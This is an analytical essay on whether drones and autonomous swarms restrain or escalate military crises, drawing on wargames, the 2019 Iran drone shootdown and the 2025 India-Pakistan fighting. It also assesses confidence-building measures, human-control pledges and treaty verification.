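*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) makes the fullest case that losing uncrewed systems can restrain a crisis. It starts from two incidents in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet with people on board, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The jet's crew is a natural explanation for the different response, since the governments and the war were the same, but there are other possible explanations. A jet is usually worth more than a drone, and this was the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down within weeks.

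Lin-Greenberg's theory of remote-controlled restraint holds that leaders send drones more readily than crewed aircraft, and have less reason to retaliate if a rival shoots a drone down, because no crew is at risk. In calculating its response, a government that has lost only a machine sees less need to destroy the weapons responsible or to prove its resolve. The loss also causes less anger, and angry people accept more risk to get revenge. A government can ignore the loss more easily, too, because its rival has no prisoner to show on television.

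In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) uses wargames, surveys and cases from American and Israeli history to extend the argument from lost drones to drone operations in general. The book also argues that drones can restrain a crisis by gathering intelligence that may prevent a dangerous confrontation, and that a drone attack provokes a less aggressive response because it is less of an affront to the target state's honour.

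Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder that runs from protests up to all-out war. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones add rungs near the bottom. A government that once had to choose between sending a diplomatic note and risking a pilot's life can now send a drone, and its rival can shoot the drone down, while both remain well short of war. He applies this to 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. The incident wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible, because the United States could not deny the flight once its pilot had been captured.

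### The same shootdown with and without a crew

Wargames can test the claim about retaliation, and Lin-Greenberg ran a set of them at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017 (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*). He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over Dakastan, a neighbouring American ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams lost a Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people on board. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander.

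| What the team recommended or discussed | Teams that lost a drone | Teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Planned to send forces for remains or wreckage | 1 of 4, and only "if easy" | 2 of 3 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate too far | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
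| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

Seven teams is a small sample, but such a clean split is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

All four teams that lost a drone responded, but they kept their responses below the level of a strike. One moved its reconnaissance flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another proposed to take the case to the United Nations, threaten sanctions, send fighters to escort later drones and warn Katunia that another attack would lead to a strike. A third sent a diplomatic protest, raised the alert level and flew another reconnaissance mission, and the fourth put on a show of force near the disputed region. These teams worried about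 their country's reputation more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and some were also setting up a harsher response to the next loss.

The players' conversations support the explanation as well as the prediction. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and the same team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players joked about the missing crew and asked where to bury the survivors. On the teams whose scenario included the deaths of four Americans, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Even so, these teams tried to limit the damage. One chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace, and another chose military hangars where a strike would probably kill few people.

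The comparison changed both whether people were on board and whether anyone died. Lin-Greenberg separated these factors in a survey of 158 US military officers, who read about a similar shootdown. The aircraft was either a drone or a crewed plane whose pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers picked one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. The difference in price is a less likely explanation. An MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator about $4 million, but the teams that lost the MC-12 never mentioned money.

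All these people were Americans with military backgrounds, and their country can replace a drone more easily than most. They also planned only one move, and their opponent never responded. The results are good evidence about a first response, but they do not show how a crisis would develop after several losses on both sides.

### The strike on Iran that Trump called off

In June 2019 an American president faced almost the same choice as the players. According to a chronology by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz at about 4 a.m. on 20 June. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, but the United States said it had been 34 kilometres from the nearest Iranian land. This was the third attack on an American drone that month, after Houthi rebels in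 Yemen shot down a Reaper and Iran fired at another and missed.

The American response changed direction within a day:

- **20 June, daytime in Washington.** President Trump wrote that Iran had made "a very big mistake". Later he suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" had fired without proper authority. He also stressed that the drone carried no crew, which would have made "a big, big difference".
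- **That night.** US forces prepared to strike three sites, with Iranian radars and missile batteries as the targets. The War Zone's *Here’s Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* (2019) cites a report that crews on Navy ships heard about the mission less than an hour before it was due.
- **Ten minutes before the strike, by Trump's account.** He asked how many people would die. A general told him 150, and he stopped the operation because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".
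- **Afterwards.** The United States imposed more sanctions and, according to Lin-Greenberg, retaliated with a cyber attack.

The details are disputed. A senior official said aircraft were already in the air, but Trump told NBC they were not and that he had never given final approval. The War Zone doubted that he could have first heard the casualty estimate so late. In a memoir passage quoted in The Nation, his national security adviser, John Bolton, wrote that Trump had approved the strikes and then objected to "too many body bags". Bolton considered the reversal "the most irrational thing I ever witnessed any President do", according to The Washington Times (2020).

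Trump's explanation fits the theory, since he compared a machine with 150 people and found the exchange unfair. But the government came very close to striking even though everyone involved knew from the start that the drone had no crew. The strike might have gone ahead if it had been expected to kill five people instead of 150. Trump had other reasons to hesitate, because he had campaigned against long wars in the Middle East and suspected that Iran's leaders had not ordered the drone shot down.

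The restraint also depended on a person asking a question at the last moment. If American forces in the area had had standing authority to destroy any battery that fired on a US aircraft, they could have killed the Iranian missile crew within minutes, and Trump would have had to decide how to handle Iran's response instead.

Iran said it had shown restraint too. The Guard's aerospace commander claimed that an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people on board had been flying near the drone and that his forces chose to spare it. An American official confirmed that a P-8 had been in the area, though the aircraft does not carry that many people. If the commander was telling the truth, the drone's lack of a crew made Iran more likely to shoot it down, as well as making the American response milder.

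### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The conflict between India and Pakistan is a harder test, because both countries have nuclear weapons and both attacked with drones. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any involvement. In *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs the fighting that followed and warns that false and unsupported claims still obscure parts of it.

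| When | What happened | What the two sides claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May, soon after 1 a.m. | India hit nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir with missiles, artillery and drones. Pakistan shot down Indian jets. | India said it had killed over 100 terrorists, Pakistan that 40 civilians had died. Pakistan claimed six jets. The evidence supports up to four. |
| Night of 7–8 May | Drones, and possibly missiles, attacked northern and western India. | India named 15 places. Pakistan denied attacking. |
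| 8 May, morning | India sent drones against Pakistani air-defence radars. | India said it had disabled a radar in Lahore. Pakistan reported four injured soldiers and one dead civilian. |
| Night of 8–9 May | A similar, perhaps larger, drone raid reached India. India again attacked air defences with drones. | India said it had destroyed another radar. Pakistan denied its own raid and claimed 48 Indian drones shot down. |
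| Night of 9–10 May | Pakistan used larger drones and ballistic missiles. India struck at least 11 military sites, mostly airbases. | Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 Indian airbases. India admitted limited damage at four places. |
| 10 May, 5 p.m. Indian time | A ceasefire took effect. | Both declared victory. Trump credited American mediation, and India did not mention it. |

McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials for BASIC, a British think tank. She writes that both sides used swarm tactics, but the attacks appear to have been mass drone raids. They came in waves, but neither BASIC nor the Stimson Center describes drones dividing up tasks in flight, and Indian press reports described many of the Pakistani drones as basic models that may have served to clutter radar screens.

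There is a good case that the drones contained the fighting. Both governments could answer an attack without sending pilots across the border, and there is no evidence that any crewed aircraft entered the other side's airspace. After the first night's raid, India said it had replied "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistan claimed to have shot down 77 Indian drones by 9 May, and India reported several hundred attacks on its territory, but neither government cited the loss of its own drones as a reason to strike. The drone exchanges apparently killed few people, while artillery, mortar and small-arms fire along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, killed more than 50. Fewer than 200 people died in the whole conflict.

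The same events also support the opposite reading, that drones escalated the fighting. Clary thinks it could have ended on 7 May, when India had hit its targets and Pakistan had shot down several jets. Drone raids gave Pakistan a cheap way to continue. The exchanges also grew. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, counts 15 places attacked in India on the first night and 36 on 8 May.

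Pakistan's denials made this worse. Pakistanis who believed their country had not attacked saw India's drones on the morning of 8 May as new aggression, while India considered them a measured reply. Even Pakistanis who accepted the Indian account may not have seen the reply as equal, because the raids on India had reached fairly small cities, while India's drones reached Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities. Each radar India destroyed also made a larger air attack easier.

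India launched that attack early on 10 May. Air Marshal Bharti, India's director general of air operations, said afterwards that "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones had led India to strike "where it would hurt". One target was Nur Khan airbase, near the capital and just over a kilometre from the offices where Pakistan plans its use of nuclear weapons. Pakistan's foreign minister said the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate", according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. That morning the Pakistani military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but about three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

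India's and Pakistan's behaviour fits Lin-Greenberg's experiments, which concern a government that has lost a drone. It fits less well with his further claim that attacks by drones provoke milder responses. India answered drones with drones for two days, but then it turned to missiles and gave the drones as the reason. Bharti gave that reason afterwards to justify the decision, though, and other causes are possible. India had apparently intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile around midnight, before its own missiles hit the airbases. Its air force also had a reason to weaken Pakistan's air defences after losing jets on the first day.

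India's loss of crewed jets also complicates the theory, because India announced no retaliation for them. It said that all its pilots were safe and at first would not say whether it had lost any aircraft. A government can evidently keep quiet about losing a crewed aircraft too, if the crew comes home. This suggests that deaths and prisoners may matter more than whether the aircraft was crewed, although the officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey treated the two kinds of loss differently even when the pilot survived.

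McClafferty concludes that the escalation was mainly deliberate, and that both governments took greater risks because they believed they could control a conventional fight. One of her interviewees expected the next crisis to start where this one had stopped, instead of "from zero". If so, extra rungs on the escalation ladder offer only temporary protection, because a government may see a drone raid as a cautious choice in one crisis and as the minimum response in the next.

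### A lost machine and a dead crew

In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, the drone was unarmed and belonged to the side that was attacked. When a swarm attacks a frigate, the defender loses sailors while the attacker loses only machines. The attacker may have little reason to escalate, but the defender has the same reasons to do so as the wargame teams whose scenario included four American deaths. A government that judges a swarm attack only by its own likely losses will therefore underestimate its rival's response.

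The loss of a swarm may also be too serious to ignore. The Predator was one aircraft from a large fleet. If a small country relies on 200 drones to guard its coast and loses 150 in an afternoon, it may no longer be able to stop an invasion, even though nobody has died. A state can therefore fear losing its forces before it can use them, even if they are uncrewed. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks could bring harsher responses once the losses weaken a state's forces, and that states with small fleets would probably reach that point sooner.

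People also have to choose restraint, usually after some discussion. The wargame teams had half an hour, and Trump had most of a day. If a swarm's software is allowed to return fire, the fact that it has lost only machines will not restrain it unless somebody has written that into its orders. Lin-Greenberg leaves this question open in his interview with MIT News, asking, "What does it look like when more drones are more autonomous?"

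### More clashes, each less dangerous

Clashes may become more frequent if drones make them less damaging. Lin-Greenberg calls this the moral hazard effect in *The Remote Revolution*, according to Vercesi's (2026) report of his February 2026 talk, and he expects conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they thought retaliation was unlikely. Uncrewed ships and aircraft also seemed safe to attack in the RAND game, which suggests that crewed forces may be better at deterring attacks.

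Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, are more pessimistic. They argue that sending machines instead of soldiers makes it politically easier to start a war. Between equally strong states, this makes small conflicts more likely, any of which could grow into a larger war. Against a weak state, it removes much of the opposition at home that might have stopped an invasion. They add that more frequent conflicts can outweigh a fall in deaths per conflict, even if the weapons work well and spare civilians. They argue from incentives and do not measure how much more often states would fight.

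A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two effects compete. Suppose two rivals have two clashes a year between crewed aircraft, and each clash has a 5% chance of leading to war. With drones, the chance per clash falls to 1%. If the clashes are independent,

chance of war in a year = 1 − (1 − chance per clash)^(number of clashes)

| Type of clash | Clashes a year | Chance that each leads to war | Chance of war in a year |
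|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 2 | 5% | 9.8% |
| Drones | 5 | 1% | 4.9% |
| Drones | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| Drones | 20 | 1% | 18.2% |

If a clash involving drones is a fifth as likely to start a war as one involving crewed aircraft, using drones makes war less likely only if it leads to fewer than about five times as many clashes. At 20 drone clashes a year, the rivals are almost twice as likely to go to war as they were with crewed aircraft, even though each incident looks minor.

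However, the clashes may not be independent. Governments could learn from them that a lost drone means little, which would lower the risk of each clash. They could also lose patience, as India appears to have done after two nights of raids. If the first drone clash of the year carried a 1% risk of war and each later one added a tenth of a percentage point, ten clashes would bring the annual chance of war to 13.6%, compared with 9.6% if the risk stayed at 1% per clash.

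Lin-Greenberg's experiments help estimate the risk that a clash will escalate, at least when the loss is a reconnaissance drone. The number of additional clashes is much harder to estimate because it depends on what governments would have done without drones. A drone probably lowers the total risk over a year if it replaces a pilot, but it adds risk if it flies a mission on which no government would have risked a pilot.

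## Measures that give leaders time

Governments can lower the risk that a clash between drones leads to war, even if they cannot predict how many clashes there will be. Some measures give a crew more seconds or minutes before it has to fire, while others give ministers more hours or days before they decide on war. A measure does little good if a government would drop it as soon as it felt threatened, so measures that also protect the force that adopts them are the most likely to last.

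### Distance between forces

A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in a minute, so each extra 3 kilometres between two forces can give the defenders another minute. Against faster weapons, the forces have to be much farther apart to gain the same amount of time.

| Weapon | Distance for an extra minute | Distance for an extra 10 minutes | Distance for an extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
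| Small drone, 50 metres a second | 3 km | 30 km | 180 km |
| Jet-powered drone, 200 metres a second | 12 km | 120 km | 720 km |
| Fast missile, 1,000 metres a second | 60 km | 600 km | 3,600 km |

Defenders gain this time only if their sensors reach far enough. A radar that detects small drones at 5 kilometres gives a crew 100 seconds, whether the drones started 10 kilometres away or 30.

Keeping drone-carrying ships away from the other side's fleet can also give leaders more time, because ships are slow. Suppose the drones have a range of 60 kilometres and two navies agree to keep their drone carriers at least 160 kilometres from each other's fleets. A carrier moving at 55 kilometres an hour would then need nearly two hours to bring a stationary fleet within range, which is long enough for ministers to ask what the ship is doing.

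The rule deprives each navy of its close view of the other. It may be impossible to follow in narrow waters such as the Strait of Hormuz, which is less than 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. An enemy could also send drones slightly over the line every week until nobody reacted, or hide them on a merchant ship, much as Ukraine smuggled its drones close to Russian bomber bases.

A keep-out zone means fewer drones come near a ship, but it also makes each one that does more alarming. Suppose that, in a crisis, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100, and that attacking drones always come within 10 kilometres of a ship. Without a zone, harmless drones come that close on half of all days, so when a drone is within that range, the chance of an attack is about 2%. With a zone, harmless drones come that close on only 2% of days, and the chance rises to 34%. Two navies that agree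 on a zone therefore also need a quick way to report a drone that has gone astray.

A government that expected war might well break the agreement and move its carriers closer, but doing so would warn its rival. Without the zone, it could have avoided giving that warning.

### Limits on the weapon itself

The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines limited how long a weapon could stay dangerous by requiring floating mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons set a similar limit on time, and a revision in January 2023 added a limit on area. An autonomous weapon must now finish its attacks within the period and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions from an operator.

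Such limits give leaders time mainly by preventing a machine from fighting on after ministers have agreed to stop, as the American submersibles did in Leys's scenario. Smaller search areas also help, because they contain fewer boats that the software could mistake for a target. If fishing boats are spread evenly, an area of 50 by 50 kilometres contains a hundred times as many as one of 5 by 5 kilometres.

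An enemy who learns a drone's area and time limits can leave the area or wait until the time is up. A time limit can also rush a commander, who may attack at 11.55 to avoid wasting single-use drones that expire at noon. Drones that can fly home and recharge avoid this problem. Jamming weakens area limits, because a drone that loses satellite navigation may not detect that it has left its area. Time limits still work because the onboard clock keeps running. Armed forces are fairly likely to keep both kinds of limit when threatened, because they can set them without an agreement and do not want stray weapons near their own troops.

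Software that holds fire by default gives the crew time to decide. It tracks the other side's drones and moves its own out of danger, but a person has to release the weapons. If an attack destroys two drones a second, a swarm of 100 will lose 20 while a supervisor takes 10 seconds to approve a reply. An enemy that knew about the delay would try to do most of its damage within those 10 seconds.

A government can accept that risk more easily for a patrol of drones than for a frigate with 200 sailors. One compromise would let the frigate's guns fire automatically at incoming weapons but require a person's approval for any attack on the launcher. But a commander can change this default in seconds, and the rival cannot see which setting is on. After losing sailors on the USS Stark, the US Navy encouraged its captains to fire sooner, and a navy that had just lost a ship to drones would probably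 set its software to fire sooner too.

Designers can also program a drone to fly home if it loses contact with its operator. This prevents a swarm from fighting on when nobody can reach it, but it also lets an enemy send the whole swarm home by jamming it. In Ukraine, where jamming is constant, neither side is likely to accept that. The 2012 directive applied a narrower restriction to drones that normally attack only targets a person has selected. If they lose contact, they may not choose new targets, but they can continue an attack that somebody has already approved, so jamming achieves less. On a peacetime patrol, a full recall sacrifices only some surveillance, so a government could reasonably keep that setting until fighting began.

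Automatic pauses are harder to arrange because a state can halt only its own weapons, whereas a stock exchange can halt every trader at once. A swarm could still stop firing for five seconds after its first few shots to see whether the other side stopped too. Suppose the pausing side loses 10 more drones if the enemy keeps firing and saves 90 if the enemy's software also stops. If only drones count, the pause is worth trying when the enemy is more than 10% likely to stop, because at 10% the expected saving (0.1 × 90) equals the expected loss (0.9 × 10).

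An enemy could start a small clash to trigger the pause and then launch its main attack during it. Allowing only one pause per clash, and continuing to shoot at incoming weapons, would reduce that danger. The other side's software would also have to recognise the pause as an offer to stop. As Laird's warning suggests, software written to exploit every opening might attack harder instead. Two rivals could solve this by agreeing on a signal and testing it together, but no rival states have publicly done so.

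### Calls between governments

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which opened that August. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other a text to translate and study and made careless remarks less likely.

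A hotline between two governments cannot stop an exchange of fire that lasts 10 seconds. Officers need longer than that just to report the fighting, and someone then has to find a minister and an interpreter. But the governments can still use it to talk before they decide whether to send more forces.

President Johnson used the hotline on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, to tell Moscow why American aircraft had taken off from a carrier. They were going to the aid of the American intelligence ship USS Liberty, which Israeli forces had attacked, but Moscow might have taken them for the start of an intervention against its Arab allies. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow could compare Johnson's explanation with what the aircraft did.

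That comparison matters because a government that had ordered an attack could also call and deny it. After an automated clash, a promise that the rival can check is worth more than an assurance. For example, a government could announce that it was pulling its drones back 30 kilometres, which would take 10 minutes, and the other side could follow them on radar.

In a crisis, the other government may not answer a call. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs. A government may be too angry to talk, or may not yet know what to say. It may also believe that a rival who cannot count on a quick explanation will take fewer risks. Contact between working-level officers can be easier to maintain. Belarus warned Poland about approaching drones in September 2025, although relations between the two countries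 were very poor.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement and a version for machines

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated how captains behaved but did not limit the size of the fleets.

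Under the agreement, ships had to keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals when they manoeuvred nearby. Captains were not to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each country gave advance notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the two countries exchanged information through naval attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

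These rules gave both captains and ministers more time. A captain who no longer had guns pointing at his ship had less reason to fire in haste. The attachés and annual meetings let naval officers settle a near-collision as a professional matter, so ministers did not have to treat it as a test of resolve.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article. Horowitz writes more cautiously that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". Its effect is hard to separate from that of the general improvement in relations in 1972. The agreement also could not stop a confrontation that a government wanted. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that had entered Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea.

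Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. States would share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially those already in the field, and notify each other of problems so that an accident would not lead to escalation. The United States and China could build on their existing talks about incidents at sea. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, and notes that states would always be somewhat unsure how autonomous a rival's system was.

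Another obstacle is that information which helps explain an accident may also help a rival make its weapons more reliable. Horowitz therefore thinks the easiest agreements to reach may be those that share safety methods without improving performance. He compares such methods to permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. But he concedes that nobody has yet worked out an equivalent for AI.

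An agreement could avoid part of the difficulty by regulating what drones do near other forces, whatever software controls them. A frigate's crew cannot tell whether a person or a program is steering 40 drones, but they can see that the drones have surrounded the ship. Two navies could agree to forbid that formation, limit how many drones may approach a crewed ship, and require drones to broadcast an identification signal. Programmers could build these rules into the software, which might then follow them more consistently than human captains have. An enemy could still exploit the rules by learning how close its drones may come without provoking a response.

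### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The American announcement used the term "SI incidents" because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". Some people compared the channel to the Cold War red telephone, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

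In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This suggests that the planners were thinking at least as much about an AI model causing damage as about two drones shooting at each other.

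A separate agreement may matter more in a military crisis. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two armed forces planned to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If a swarm fired on a ship in the South China Sea, officials would need to know in advance which channel to use. Otherwise one side might try to reach a military headquarters while the other waited for a call at its AI office.

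### Promises of human control

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz. It is not legally binding, but its endorsers accept that armed forces should test AI and autonomous systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. These safeguards would help most with accidental escalation. But China and Russia had not joined by the end of 2024, so the declaration did not cover the rivalries in which a swarm would be most dangerous. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 version left this out.

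According to Bessent, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, including those that don't concern nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

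The broad wording would cover every shot a drone fired. The narrower versions would let a patrol drone return fire on its own, provided people made any "major" decisions. A person might also count as involved after approving a whole area for attack, as some operators in Ukraine reportedly do. The agreement would then protect the time leaders have for political decisions without slowing tactical ones.

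Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America noted that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Without a text or a definition of a major action, it would be difficult to show that either side had broken the promise. The promise does give diplomats a principle to cite when they negotiate more precise rules.

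### The Geneva decision and the case for a ban

The main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement that restricts particular weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer counted 19 governments that wanted a ban. Halfway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figures are not directly comparable, because a binding agreement might only regulate some of these weapons rather than ban them all.

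The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The CCW decides by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The Science Diplomat reported that experts had two years to write the text. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

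Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines. They could then adopt stronger rules without Russian or American consent. But a treaty without those two countries would do little to slow a crisis between them. Members may also leave a treaty if they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban.

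Altmann and Sauer give strategic, legal and moral reasons for banning attacks that no person has approved. Strategically, a ban would slow both sides at once. Someone could notice a mistake before the next counterattack, and neither side would have to fear losing because its rival's machines reacted faster. The ban would not cover AI or robots themselves, and they point to the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which left other military lasers legal.

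The ban on blinding lasers is a useful model for drafting a ban on autonomous weapons, but it gives less reason to expect that states would accept one. Armed forces gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, whereas renouncing autonomy would mean giving up drones that can reach their targets despite jamming. Ships also need defences that fire without waiting for approval, so a treaty would have to distinguish these from other autonomous weapons, although the boundary is unclear. When Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017, they considered autonomous weapons not yet operational, so a ban could have been preventive. States would now have to give up a weapon that has already killed people in Zaporizhzhia.

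Even under a ban, each side might keep autonomous software ready in case the other cheated, and in a crisis each might fear that its rival had just switched it on. But a ban would keep patrols under human control on ordinary days, when a single mistaken shot is easiest to contain. It would not cover mass drone raids or swarms whose operators approve each target, and a rival can still misread either one.

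Altmann and Sauer also consider three weaker options. They reject a moratorium because states could break it too easily, and they object that a voluntary code of conduct would not make crises more stable. The third option is an agreement among the leading powers to limit or prevent encounters between swarms and to forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state able to build such weapons would accept losing military capability.

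That objection is strongest against rules that would apply in wartime. A rule that kept swarms apart only in peacetime and during a crisis would still let each side use them once a war began. Both sides would lose surveillance and some readiness to attack by surprise, but giving up surprise attacks is much of the agreement's purpose.

### Checking who ordered an attack

Any rule about human control is hard to verify, because the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a single checkbox on the operator's screen. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see which setting a drone uses by looking at it. Altmann and Sauer think that no state would let foreigners inspect the software that runs its weapons. Even if a state did, it could change the software within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

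They therefore propose investigating attacks after they happen. Each weapon would have a "glass box", a secure digital recorder for all the sensor and control data that passed between the machine and its human operators or supervisors. If other states suspected an illegal autonomous attack, they could ask the owner to give the records, in encrypted form, to an international monitoring body. Investigators could then see whether a person had selected the target.

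The first difficulty is that an attack drone usually destroys itself, along with any recorder on board. The control station would need its own copy of the record, which it can receive only while the drone has a radio link. For a drone like the V2U, which has no link, the best record would be the instructions loaded before launch. Those would still show whether a person had chosen a specific target or only an area to search.

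A state might also forge the records. Altmann and Sauer suggest that tamper-resistant databases such as blockchains could help. A simpler method is to compute a short code from each record and send it to the monitoring body immediately. Investigators would notice any later change because the altered record would produce a different code. The code reveals nothing useful about the drone's sensors. But it shows only that the record hasn't changed since the code was sent, and a state could have written a program that pressed "approve" without a person involved.

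A genuine record of approval may be weak evidence of human judgement. An operator who approved 100 targets in two seconds would have formally ordered every attack but could not have examined the targets. A treaty would therefore need to require records of the operator's identity, the time of each approval and the information on the operator's screen. States would resist sharing the screen images, which could reveal how well their sensors work.

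Despite these gaps, a duty to share records would make a refusal stronger evidence of a deliberate probe. In the earlier example of a drone crossing a border, states shared their logs after 20% of real accidents and 5% of deliberate probes, so a refusal lowered the chance of an accident only from 50% to 46%. If a treaty raised the first figure to 90% and left the second unchanged, a refusal would lower the chance of an accident to about 10%, while sharing would raise it to 95%.

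An international inquiry would still be too slow for most crises, because collecting and comparing the records could take weeks. The government that owns the weapon can read its own copy of the records much sooner. If a minister learned within minutes that no officer had ordered a shot, the government could stop similar drones from firing and explain the mistake in its first call to the rival government. Without the record, it might issue a denial that the wreckage later disproved.
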